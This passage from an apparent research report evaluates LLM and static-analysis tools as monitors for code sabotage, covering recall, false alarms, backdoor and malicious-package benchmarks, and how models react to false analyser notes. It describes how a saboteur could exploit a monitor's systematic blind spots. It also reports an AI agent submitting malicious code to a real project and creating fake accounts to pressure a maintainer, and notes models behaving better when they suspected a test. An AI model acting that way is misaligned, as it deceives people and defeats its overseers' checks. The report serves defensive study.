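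The labels for the other tools are less certain. Li and colleagues estimate that 98% of all the labels are correct, after adjusting for how they drew the sample. The other 2% is about 120 warnings, which is negligible compared with the 5,896 false alarms but significant compared with the 546 warnings that Codex accepted as real. If most of the mistakes were real flaws that Codex had dismissed, the tools found noticeably more than the table suggests, though their false discovery rates would still be high.

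The precision measure in the first part of the study has a different weakness. A warning in a file with a known flaw counted as false if it didn't match that flaw, even if it pointed to another real one. The two agents' combined precision of 32% in C and C++ is therefore probably an underestimate for those files.

### Why the warnings were false

Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 355 warnings by hand and identified eight causes of false alarms. Codex then assigned one of these causes to each of the 5,896 warnings. People agreed with 88% of the assignments they checked.

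By this count, 63% of the false alarms began when a tool misjudged an operation, for example by mistaking a harmless function for a dangerous one. Another 15% came from the tool missing context in other functions. In 9% the tool overlooked a check, a clean-up step or something similar that made the code safe.

The first figure depends partly on how Li and colleagues classified the false alarms. They gave each one a single cause and checked for misjudged operations first, so a warning with that fault and another was counted only as a misjudged operation. The figure also depends heavily on IRIS with the old GPT-4, which produced 1,870 of the false alarms, nearly a third, of which 1,640 were misjudged operations. The breakdown by tool is more informative. For CodeQL, the most common cause was missing context from other functions, at 36%, followed by paths that the values in the program rule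 out, at 20%. For Claude Code, misjudged operations made up 42%, missing context 19% and overlooked safeguards 18%.

In one of its false alarms, Claude Code reported a leak in a Linux function that receives a memory pool from its caller and sets up two things in it. If the second step fails, the function returns without undoing the first. But the caller still owns the pool, and when it detects the failure it destroys the whole pool, including the part already set up. Claude Code failed to look for this release in another function. That is almost the reverse of its mistake in ImageMagick, where it relied on a release that the program would never reach, so a simple rule about early returns would get one of the two cases wrong.

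Another false alarm involved two functions with the same name. Vim has one `gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar` for Windows and another for the operating system Haiku, and any one build contains only one of them. Vim calls the function twice in a row. A model matched the first call to the Haiku version and the second to the Windows version, which cannot happen in any build.

Codex may have raised so few false alarms because it has a higher threshold for reporting, which would also fit its lower recall in Java. Li and colleagues take its tool use as a sign of more careful checking, since it made 32 tool calls, such as searches and file reads, for every warning, while Claude Code made 21. This ratio is weak evidence, because an agent that reports less gets a higher ratio for the same number of calls. Per project, Codex made fewer calls than Claude Code, about 59 compared with 113.

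### What a scan costs

| Tool | Average cost per project | Average time per project |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | $5.38 | 15 minutes |
| Claude Code | $9.67 | 13 minutes |
| IRIS | $2.02 | 36 minutes |
| INFERROI | $12.99 | 44 minutes |
| LLMDFA | $58.29 | 25 hours |
| RepoAudit | $85.15 | 3.3 hours |
| CodeQL | no model fees | 21 minutes |
| Semgrep | no model fees | under 1 minute |

RepoAudit cost up to $1,247.66 on a single project with its original model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. The general agents cost far less and found more vulnerabilities, so high recall doesn't have to be expensive.

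Li and colleagues put the cost per warning at $2.93 for Codex and $1.77 for Claude Code. Per real warning, however, Codex was cheaper, at about $3.70 compared with $8.30 for Claude Code. These figures leave out the time people spend reading false warnings. The researchers needed 150 hours for 355 warnings, or about 25 minutes each, which in most companies would cost more than the model.

Model fees have also fallen quickly. In the test by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $1.85 per attempt, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost four cents and succeeded 58% of the time. Monitors now often read only the change itself, but at four cents an attempt, a developer could afford to have an agent examine the surrounding project for every change.

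## Repeated runs and different models: three comparisons by security firms

Another run or another model may catch a flaw that a monitor missed, depending on the kind of miss. Suppose a monitor finds half of all flaws in an average run. If it has an even chance of finding each flaw on every run, five runs together will find 97% of them. If it always finds the same half, five runs will find only that half. Systematic misses, which recur on every run, are more worrying for sabotage because someone who knows the monitor can predict them.

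Semgrep, Snyk and Echo, which all sell security products, have each published relevant comparisons. Semgrep and Snyk sell static analysers, so they benefit if readers conclude that anyone using a model needs an analyser too. Researchers at two Berlin universities ran a similar test without that commercial interest, which helps to check the firms' results.

### What Semgrep's percentages measure

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) is mainly of historical interest, since it tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini. The agents searched 11 open-source Python web applications for six kinds of flaw, one kind at a time. Semgrep's staff then checked all 445 reports by hand. The table shows how many reports were correct for four of the six kinds.

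| Kind of flaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorisation | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |

These percentages are the shares of reports that were correct, so they measure precision, not recall, although Semgrep calls them true positive rates. *Evaluating AI Vulnerability Detection* (DeLancey, 2025), a summary that Semgrep sponsored, uses the same term. Claude Code's 22% means that 22% of its reports of missing authorisation were correct, not that it found 22% of the flaws. Semgrep could not measure misses because nobody knew how many flaws the applications contained.

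Both agents searched the same applications, so the counts still show some misses. If each correct report describes a separate flaw, Codex missed at least 12 cross-site scripting flaws that Claude Code found, and Claude Code missed at least three path traversals that Codex found.

Missing authorisation means a program shows or changes a record without checking that the user is allowed to do so. A short invented function has this flaw.

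```python
1  def show_invoice(request):
2      invoice = find_invoice(request.args["id"])
3      return page(invoice)
```

If `find_invoice` handles the number safely, no tainted data reaches a dangerous operation. The problem is a missing check that the invoice belongs to the user. A fixed rule has trouble detecting this, because each project checks permissions in its own way and some records are public. A model can read how the project's other functions check permissions and notice that this one doesn't. Claude Code proposed repairs based on the checks it had seen elsewhere.

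In a SQL injection, text from a user becomes part of a database command, so a reviewer has to trace that text through the code, often across several files. Semgrep concludes that models are good at understanding context but bad at tracing data in this way.

The figures support that conclusion less than they seem to. Ten of Claude Code's 13 correct reports of missing authorisation came from one application, where all ten of its reports were right. In the other ten applications, 3 of its 49 reports were right (6%), about the same rate as for SQL injection. Precision also falls when flaws are rare, and these applications may have contained very few SQL injections, because common web frameworks build database commands safely by default.

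A newer test, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), does measure recall, using 144 confirmed missing-authorisation flaws in four codebases. Among models given only a standard prompt, Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 38% of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest precision, 89%, but found only 7% of the flaws. These models therefore still miss most flaws of a kind that Semgrep had considered their strength.

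The software and instructions around the model, which Semgrep calls the harness, mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses. Semgrep sells one of the harnesses in the comparison.

### The same model, run again

In its 2025 study, Semgrep ran the search for missing authorisation three times on three of the applications. On one application, the runs produced 3, 6 and 11 reports, which only partly overlapped. Semgrep suspects that agents lose details when they summarise what they have read to make room for more, but it didn't test this. The counts include both real flaws and false alarms, which may not vary equally from run to run.

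In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five set-ups of Claude models each examine ten small JavaScript applications five times. They sorted the models' reports by whether each one matched a finding on a reference list, which held 44 findings from Snyk Code, the firm's own static analyser. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort had the highest recall, 81%.

The models matched 158 reference findings at least once, counted separately for each set-up, and 134 of these in all five runs. They also made 161 reports that matched no reference finding. Of these, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five.

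Each of the five set-ups could have matched 44 findings, or 220 in total. The models found 134 of these in every run, 24 in some runs and 62 in none. Most of the misses were therefore systematic, and running the same set-up again could recover only some of the 24.

The independent test also found that some models' results vary between runs. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, gave six models four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw. They used five prompts and ran every combination three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same outcome in all three runs for 95% of its 20 combinations of plugin and prompt, compared with 50% for two Qwen models.

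Gemini usually gave the same result on repeated runs, even when it missed the flaw. The published rates imply that it found the flaw every time in nine combinations, twice in one, and never in ten. Claude Opus 4.6 varied more, but repeating the runs helped. It found the flaw in 63% of single runs, and at least once in 15 of the 20 combinations (75%).

The five combinations that Claude never got right all involved the plugin Responsive Lightbox. No model found its flaw in any of 90 runs. The plugin escapes a user's text, which should make it harmless on a web page, but then changes the escaped text, which undoes the protection. Neef and colleagues found from the logs that the models that examined this code noted the escaping and classified the text as safe. The models may also have skipped the code because it matters only when an administrator turns on an option that is off by default. Semgrep's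 free analyser missed this flaw too, along with the other three.

### One pattern in many places

All five Claude set-ups in Snyk's test found only about half of the path traversals. The largest application, a to-do list with file attachments, repeats the same risky pattern at several points where it deletes a file. Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort missed every path traversal in that application in all five runs. Tal and colleagues observe that the model found some representative problems but did not list the repeated ones.

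Suppose a program deletes files in twelve places, and in nine of them a user can control the file name. An analyser with a suitable rule checks all twelve in the same way, tracing each name back to its origin, and reports nine. It gives the same result when run again the next day. A model has no list of places to check unless someone makes one, and it may stop after finding two good examples. In the REVELIO experiment in the previous section, recall rose when software forced the model through every step, which fits this explanation.

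One correct warning is enough for a monitor to stop a change. The places it did not list matter later, if the coding agent fixes only what the monitor named and resubmits the change.

An analyser also repeats its mistakes from run to run. In the to-do application, Snyk Code missed a probable SQL injection that all 25 model runs reported. The benchmark used Snyk Code's findings as the reference list, so it counted the models' reports as wrong and gave Snyk Code 100% by construction. Similarly, if Snyk Code raises a false alarm, a model that correctly reports nothing loses recall.

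Tal and colleagues acknowledge that the reference is circular, and Snyk (2026) plans to add an independent one. The scoring also favoured the models by counting a report as a match if it named the right kind of flaw, even in the wrong place.

A report can appear in every run and still be wrong. In another application, all 25 model runs reported a SQL injection in a function that prints the command without sending it to a database. This false alarm and the probable flaw that Snyk Code missed could account for ten of the 22 unmatched reports that appeared in every run, since each would count once for every set-up.

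### Three models and 121 potential issues

Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, using the same search procedure for each model. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models produced 446 findings. Echo removed duplicates, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that no outside input could reach, which left 121 potential issues. All three models found one of these issues, two models found each of another 20, and only one model found each of the remaining 100. IT Business Net based the headline of *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) on the single shared issue.

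The models also differed on severity. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour. Testing showed that its severity was low. A developer who sends back every change above a fixed suspicion score could therefore make different decisions depending on the model, even when all of the models detect the same issue.

Two runs of the same model can disagree. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) compared 24 set-ups, each of which searched one production codebase twice. Depending on the set-up, the two runs shared between 35% and 83% of their combined findings. Mitchell reports no comparison of a model with itself, so some of the disagreement between models in Echo's study may be ordinary variation between runs rather than evidence that each model has its own blind spots.

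Their study found 265 confirmed security flaws (by coincidence the same number as in Li and colleagues' test). Only one model found each of 38 of these flaws, or 14%, compared with 83% of Echo's issues. The two figures are compatible because, with 24 set-ups, there were many more chances for a second model to find each flaw. The best set-up, GLM-5.3, found 60% of the flaws in its two runs.

In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl describes a spread more like Echo's. Only two of the 53 categories of weakness in two applications appeared in all four models' results. However, one model examined only one of the applications, and the counts include unvalidated findings.

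### An illustration: how many issues did all three models miss?

Ecologists use a formula called Chao2 to estimate how many species a series of surveys has missed. It is based on the idea that if many species turn up in only one survey and few in two, many others probably turned up in none. The calculation below applies the formula to Echo's counts as an illustration. Echo did not publish such an estimate.

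Let N be the number of issues in the code, and suppose each model independently finds each issue with the same probability p.

| Issue found by | Expected number | Echo's count |
|---|---|---|
| No model | N(1 − p)³ | unknown |
| Exactly one | 3Np(1 − p)² | 100 |
| Exactly two | 3Np²(1 − p) | 20 |
| All three | Np³ | 1 |

The expected number of issues that no model finds, N(1 − p)³, equals the square of the expected number found by exactly one model, divided by three times the expected number found by exactly two. With Echo's counts, this is 100² / (3 × 20), or about 167. Chao2 for three surveys gives the same result, usually written as two thirds of 100² / (2 × 20). There would then be about 288 issues in all, and each model would find one in six. The formula for issues found by all three models gives 1.3, close to the one that Echo observed.

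The good fit is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. Some issues are harder to find than others, and the counts give no information about those that no model can recognise, so the true number could be far higher. Models trained on similar data may also tend to find the same issues, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate would be too high if the models tended to search different parts of the code.

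The estimate also depends heavily on the 100 issues with a single finder, and many of those may not be real flaws. The models had rated 55 issues high or critical. Echo sent these for further testing, which confirmed only 31 at high severity. If 30 of the 100 were false alarms, the estimate would fall from 167 to 82. It would also fall if some reports that Echo counted as separate issues were duplicates.

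### What another run or another model adds

More runs bring more false alarms. The monitor in the first section cleared 95% of harmless changes. If a developer ran it five times on each change and acted on any warning, it would clear only 77%, assuming its errors were independent between runs. The 980 harmless changes would then cause about 222 false alarms instead of 49.

A developer could instead act only on findings that recur. In Snyk's data, requiring two appearances in five runs would remove 80 of the 161 unmatched reports and at most 24 of the 158 matched ones. But the real flaws this rule removed would be ones that a single run usually misses, and finding those is the reason for running the model again.

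*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeated runs help in finding known flaws. In the system it tested, fixed rules pick out suspicious places in the code and a model judges each one. The researchers ran the system ten times with GPT-5 mini on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library in which people later found 21 vulnerabilities. A typical run reported one of them, and the ten runs together reported four. The model also judged the code containing a fifth, but no run reported it. The other 16 never reached the model, because the rules didn't select them or a filter removed them, so more runs would not have found them.

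Using a stronger model on the same places added little. One run of GPT-5 mini reported 78% of GPT-5.5's findings, almost the same as the 79% overlap between two runs of GPT-5 mini. Ten runs together reported at least 97%. These findings are mostly unconfirmed, but the result differs sharply from Echo's. A likely reason is that the rules had already determined which places the models checked, so the models could differ only in their verdicts. A monitor that reads a short change similarly has little choice of where to look, so a second model may add less there than in a search of a whole project.

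Changing the whole tool helped more in a test on wolfSSL, an encryption library with 64 known flaws. Wu and colleagues found 33 with GPT-5 mini and two more with Kimi K2.5 in the same system. Three other tools, built around GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found another eight. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of their models. No tool found the other 21 flaws, four of which are in assembly code and a header file that none of the tools could process.

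## Flaws planted on purpose: hidden backdoors and malicious packages

Almost all the flaws in the tests so far were honest mistakes or researchers' imitations of them. Recall in such a test is an average over the mix of flaws programmers make by accident, but a saboteur can plant a different mix. Suppose a monitor finds 90% of a common kind of flaw and 30% of a rare kind, and nine in ten accidental flaws are of the common kind. Its recall on accidental flaws is 84%, but if someone plants only the rare kind, its recall is only 30%.

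That is close to a worst case. To choose a flaw the monitor will miss, the saboteur has to know where the monitor is weak, which is harder if the developer keeps the monitor's results private. The flaw also has to serve the saboteur's purpose without breaking the program, and many accidental bugs would be useless to an attacker.

Discovery also does more damage to a saboteur than to a programmer who made an honest mistake. The programmer can fix the bug and move on, but a plainly deliberate flaw casts suspicion on everything the agent has written. If a monitor had a 30% chance of catching each of five planted flaws, and the chances were independent, it would catch at least one 83% of the time. The real figure would be lower if the misses were systematic, as most were in Snyk's test. Catching a flaw also casts suspicion on the agent's other work only if someone recognises that the flaw was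 deliberate.

Code that the task doesn't need can also reveal sabotage. If a change meant to print the date on an invoice also sends the customer list to an outside address, a reviewer can question the second part without tracing values through the code. A planted flaw that looks like an ordinary bug gives no such clue.

### The July 2026 incident

An AI agent has already tried to get malicious code into a real project. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a security exercise in which seven models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting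 incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The human maintainer recognised that the code was malicious and rejected it, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, although in some runs a faulty task description made the exercise look impossible to solve within the set limits.

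*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, AISI, October 2026) tested whether this was an isolated case by running eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario included a security challenge with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

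| Model | Attempted delivery (% of runs) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 |

The low rates are less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mainly cited a practical obstacle rather than the attack being harmful or out of scope. The newer Claude models often treated the scenario as a likely test of their alignment, and may have behaved better for that reason. The rate for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs the model's output described its tool results as fabricated.

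The incident and the simulations show that agents can write malicious code and will sometimes try to get others to accept it. They don't show how often a coding agent would sabotage its own developer's product, because these agents were working on an attack exercise and aimed the code at outsiders. One refused submission is also weak evidence of how reliably reviewers would catch such code.

### Backdoors in compiled programs

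Researchers can measure recall on deliberate flaws by planting some themselves. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the company Quesma. The researchers added backdoors, code that gives an outsider secret access, to open-source network programs such as the web server lighttpd. They then compiled the programs into machine code, which removes most of the names and structure that make source code readable.

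The agents received only the compiled program and tools that translate machine code back into a rough form of C. In most detection tasks, an agent had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor. In a few, it had to identify which of three programs had a backdoor, and this was no easier. The tests also included clean programs to measure false alarms.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed 49% of the detection tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 37%. Grabowski and colleagues say a skilled person could spot the backdoors relatively easily. The models also falsely reported problems in clean programs 28% of the time. The researchers would expect a practical tool to do so less than 0.001% of the time.

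The amount of reasoning made a large difference. In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, which gives results for 26 models, GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors with its reasoning effort set to extra high, but 9% without that setting. At extra high it raised no false alarms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found slightly more backdoors (49%) but had a false-alarm rate of 17%. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, and only some of them use clean programs, so a measured false-alarm rate of zero could still mean a true rate of several percent.

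In one failed task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a system command, but assumed this was a normal feature. It never traced where the command came from, as taint analysis would. But one example can't show how many of the failures were of this type.

BinaryAudit does not report separate results for taint, aliasing and bounds, and no public test appears to report recall on deliberate flaws that way. Haroon and colleagues inserted off-by-one faults, but these imitated ordinary mistakes, so they don't show how well models catch deliberate flaws.

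A monitor would probably do better than these agents, because it reads source code and usually has only a small change to check. The results also date from early 2026.

### Malicious packages

Attackers regularly publish packages (ready-made code for other programs to use) that steal data or run harmful commands. These packages offer many real examples of sabotage, though by people rather than models. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. The table shows six of the tools. The last column is calculated from the published recall, precision and counts.

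| Tool | Basis for its verdict | Malicious found (%) | Harmless cleared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | Language model, shown similar known attacks | 93.8 | 98.5 |
| SocketAI | Language model, shown only the code | 44.4 | 99.3 |
| GuardDog | Fixed rules, including taint rules | 89.9 | 97.5 |
| GENIE | Data-flow queries in CodeQL | 46.1 | 99.9 |
| OSSGadget | Text patterns | 91.6 | 20.7 |
| Packj (without running code) | Any use of a sensitive operation | 98.7 | 14.5 |

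Guo and colleagues attribute these differences to the gap between what code can do and what its author intends. The same operation can start a harmless build script or an attack. Packj flags it in both cases, so it finds nearly all the malicious packages but clears few of the harmless ones. A tool needs some evidence of intent to distinguish them better.

IntelGuard and SocketAI both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, but IntelGuard's recall was 49 percentage points higher. IntelGuard looks up similar attacks in a collection drawn from more than 8,000 threat reports and asks the model whether the code's behaviour fits the package's stated purpose. SocketAI has the model judge the code and then challenge its own verdict. The researchers attribute the whole gap to how each tool structures the model's evidence, but the tools differ in more than their access to known attacks. SocketAI reads at most 20 files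 per package, and challenging its own verdicts led the model to withdraw correct warnings. The researchers also had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, so the original may perform better.

Known attacks are especially useful here because attackers often publish the same malicious code under many package names. The threat reports may describe some of the packages in the test. A monitor that reads changes to a private project would have fewer similar known attacks to compare them with.

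The high scores are also weak evidence that the tools can follow data through a program. GuardDog has taint rules that check whether sensitive data reaches the network, but two of its 22 rules, one for installation scripts and one for suspicious links, account for over 90% of its detections. In 21% of the malicious packages, the attack was entirely in the installation commands, so there was no malicious JavaScript to analyse. About 80% of the packages contained no attempt at concealment, so we can infer little from the results about how well the tools would catch a careful saboteur.

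Attacks were easier to recognise when a package combined related actions. Averaged across the tools, detection was 40% when a package only collected information about the computer, 72% when it only sent data out, and 85% when it did both. Results also varied with the type of attack. IntelGuard found 98.5% of the packages that sent out stolen data, but only 62.5% of those that inserted malicious content into web pages.

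GuardDog's measured recall may be somewhat too high because of how the researchers checked the labels. Three experts reviewed each package, but they used GuardDog and OSSGadget to decide which parts of the code to read. If neither tool flagged the malicious part, the experts could have concluded that the package was mislabelled and removed it from the collection.

Combining GuardDog with a language model helped find more malicious packages. When a warning from either tool was enough to flag a package, GuardDog and IntelGuard together found 97.4% of the malicious ones, so GuardDog caught about 58% of those IntelGuard missed. It would have caught about 90% if the two tools' misses had been unrelated. False alarms rose from 108 to about 258. Adding GuardDog helped SocketAI much more, raising its recall from 44% to 95%.

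### Python packages and the size of the test

Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models on packages from PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*. They collected 370 malicious and 3,700 harmless packages, but to save money they tested detection on one file each from 10 malicious and 93 harmless ones. The models' average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. A model that caught all 10 malicious packages but also flagged 30 harmless ones would score 0.40. Most models caught most of the malicious packages, and false alarms were the more common error.

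Every model judged the same files under five kinds of instructions and up to three randomness settings, which produced 19,570 answers. Only ten of the files were malicious, and repeated answers about them don't make the sample more varied, so the test can't measure recall precisely. The harmless packages were also short, with at most 260 lines.

In a second test, the models had to identify what made each of the 370 malicious packages malicious. They scored an F1 of 0.69 for naming the general type of behaviour, but only 0.48 for choosing the specific signs from a list of 47. They recognised familiar code patterns but tended to miss signs that depended on context or the author's intent. They did worse on longer packages, and model size made no meaningful difference. Ryan and colleagues recommend using such models to pick out packages for people to examine, not to explain what a package does.

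*Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also found that models did worse as Python packages grew. They had particular trouble connecting related code that was far apart. On large packages they did much worse than OSSGadget, the pattern-matching tool that wrongly flagged about 79% of the harmless packages in the npm study. How models rank against conventional tools therefore seems to depend heavily on which packages researchers choose.

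### False alarms in daily use

Malicious packages are far rarer in a registry than in these test sets. *MalGuard* and *One Detector Fits All* scanned new PyPI uploads as they arrived, using trained classifiers instead of language models that read the code. Their results therefore show how many false alarms reviewers might have to handle, but not how well a language-model monitor works.

*MalGuard* (2025) scanned 64,348 packages and flagged 144, of which people confirmed 113 as malicious. Most of the 31 false alarms were test demos that used suspicious operations but did no harm. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) scanned 91,949 packages over 37 days, using a detector tuned to flag 0.1% of harmless packages. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms. Neither scan can show recall, the share of all malicious packages that the detector caught.

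The second scan found about one malicious package per 1,000. At that frequency, IntelGuard would raise about 16 false alarms for every correct warning if its error rates stayed the same as in the npm test, where fewer than 2% of its warnings were wrong. The real number of false alarms might be lower, because popular packages like those in the npm test tend to cause more of them than other packages do. But sabotage may be much rarer among a developer's own changes than among new uploads to a public registry. If so, nearly all of a monitor's warnings would be about harmless code or honest mistakes.

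## Giving the model an analyser's findings: a controlled experiment

Static analysers and language models often miss different flaws, so a developer could run both and act on a warning from either. Many systems instead put the analyser's findings in the model's prompt and let the model decide. The model can then build on the analyser's work, but an error by the analyser can also mislead it. ZhiHong Liu and Shuyao Gao measured both effects in *Trusting the Tool*, the paper mentioned under off-by-one errors for its pilot on predicting program output.

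The experiment used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of security fixes. Each pair consists of a function with a known flaw and its fixed version. In each audit, a model read one function, with or without notes from an analyser, reasoned step by step and then judged it vulnerable or safe. Eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI carried out 16,572 audits in total.

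### Notes on one operation

Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser so they could control whether each note was true. It lists the operations that can go wrong in a function, such as reading from an array, dividing or freeing memory. For each operation, its notes give the conditions that hold on every path to it, and any important condition that the function doesn't guarantee. An invented function shows what these notes look like.

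```c
1  int get_price(int *prices, int count, int item) {
2      if (item >= count) return -1;
3      return prices[item]; }
```

Line 2 rejects item numbers that are too large but accepts negative ones, which would make line 3 read memory before the start of the price list. Making line 2 reject negative numbers too would fix this.

| Version | True note on line 3 | False note on line 3 |
|---|---|---|
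| Flawed | `item` is below `count`. Nothing rules out a negative `item`. | `item` is below `count`. Line 2 checks that `item` is not negative. |
| Fixed | `item` is below `count` and not negative. | `item` is below `count`. Nothing rules out a negative `item`. |

The false note on the flawed version describes a check that doesn't exist (a false assurance), and the one on the fixed version reports an existing check as missing (a false alarm). A model can refute either note by reading the function.

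Any note about line 3 draws the model's attention to that line, which contains the flaw. In a comparison between a false note and no note, that benefit could have hidden the harm done by the false content. The researchers therefore compared false notes with true notes about the same operations in the same function.

The main comparisons used 187 of the pairs, or 374 functions, under six conditions. Some conditions apply to fewer functions because they require an analyser finding near the fix. The models never saw the fix itself.

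| Notes in the prompt | Functions |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| All the analyser's notes, true | 374 |
| True notes on operations near the fix | 189 |
| True notes on other operations | 183 |
| False assurances (flawed versions only) | 83 |
| False alarms (fixed versions only) | 97 |

### True notes changed little

With all the true notes in the prompt, accuracy rose by only two percentage points in both configurations tested under this condition, which was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of three points to a gain of seven. Notes on operations near the fix raised accuracy by six points in one configuration and four in the other, again not significantly, and notes on other operations had no effect. In practice, nobody could select the notes near the fix without already knowing the fix.

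The two configurations were the same DeepSeek model without reasoning (deepseek-chat) and with it (deepseek-flash). Without notes, deepseek-chat found 45% of the flawed functions and wrongly flagged roughly 27% of the fixed ones, while deepseek-flash found 78% and wrongly flagged 64%. Reasoning made the model more likely to flag both kinds of function, but no better at telling them apart.

A small trial on 30 pairs suggests that the format of the notes can make a model less accurate even when the notes are true. Deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and in 11 with them. When Liu and Gao presented the notes as a checklist, the model got only five or six pairs right, because it called more functions safe once it had worked through the items. The REVELIO experiment, in which software forced a model through a fixed procedure, had the opposite result. That procedure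 made the model look at every function, whereas a checklist of an analyser's notes covers only what the analyser checked for.

### False assurances and false alarms

The next table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that the first four configurations gave with true and false notes about the same operations.

| Model | Flawed: true notes | Flawed: false assurances | Fixed: true notes | Fixed: false alarms |
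|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75 | 64 | 67 | 79 |
| deepseek-flash (reasoning) | 87 | 90 | 37 | 55 |
| deepseek-v4-pro (reasoning) | 97 | 83 | 29 | 32 |
| qwen-plus | 88 | 87 | 31 | 39 |

Given false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten flawed functions that it had found with true notes, and found only one that it had missed with them. Deepseek-v4-pro had a similar drop, but on only 29 functions, so it could be due to chance. The other two models had no measurable drop. False alarms did not lower accuracy for any of the four models, and they raised it significantly for deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash.

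Accuracy is a poor measure of how far a model follows the notes. Qwen-plus called more than two thirds of the fixed functions vulnerable even with true notes, which left little room for false alarms to lower its accuracy further. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far false notes shift verdicts towards what the notes claim. For false assurances, this shift is the increase in the share of flawed functions called safe; for false alarms, it is the increase in the share of fixed functions called vulnerable. The asymmetry is the first increase minus the second.

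Excluding the few answers without a verdict, false assurances raised the share of flawed functions that deepseek-chat called safe from 25% to 36%, a shift of +0.11. False alarms lowered the share of fixed functions it called vulnerable from 33% to 21%, a shift of −0.12. The asymmetry, the first shift minus the second, is about +0.23. It would be zero if the model followed both kinds of note equally.

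The researchers devised this measure after seeing the first four sets of results, so they needed new data to test it. They wrote down their prediction and analysis, then ran seven models they had not used before. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24), and it was positive for every model except Kimi K2.6, which flagged nearly everything and was hardly affected by either kind of false note. False assurances significantly lowered detection for four of the new models, by 19 percentage points each for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max. False alarms again did not significantly lower accuracy for any model.

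False alarms that backfired, rather than false assurances that worked, accounted for about a third of the asymmetry in the new models and most of it in the first four configurations. So a positive asymmetry doesn't by itself show that a model relies on assurances.

The drop of up to 19 points also has two possible causes: the model gains a wrong hint and loses a correct one, because the false assurance replaces the true warning about the missing check, as in the table for `get_price`. True notes near the fix had raised deepseek-chat's detection by about six points over no notes. If that gain was similar on the 83 functions with false assurances, the false assurances lowered its detection by only about five points compared with having no analyser.

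One remedy that Liu and Gao tried supports this reading. They deleted every assurance from the notes, including the false ones, and deepseek-chat still did no better on the flawed functions. Perhaps the model treats any operation that the notes list without a warning as safe. The difference between a false assurance and a missing warning matters little to a developer, because an analyser that wrongly concludes that a check exists will normally also fail to warn that it is missing. But it means that the 19 points measure the full effect of the analyser's error, only part of which comes from the model's reliance on the false assurances.

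### A search that starts and a search that ends

The models' answers suggest that the two kinds of false note have different effects because models tend to look for a check when told it is missing, but not when told it is present. After a false alarm, a model typically went to the operation, quoted the supposedly missing check and dismissed the note. After a false assurance, it more often repeated the assurance as fact and moved on to other operations.

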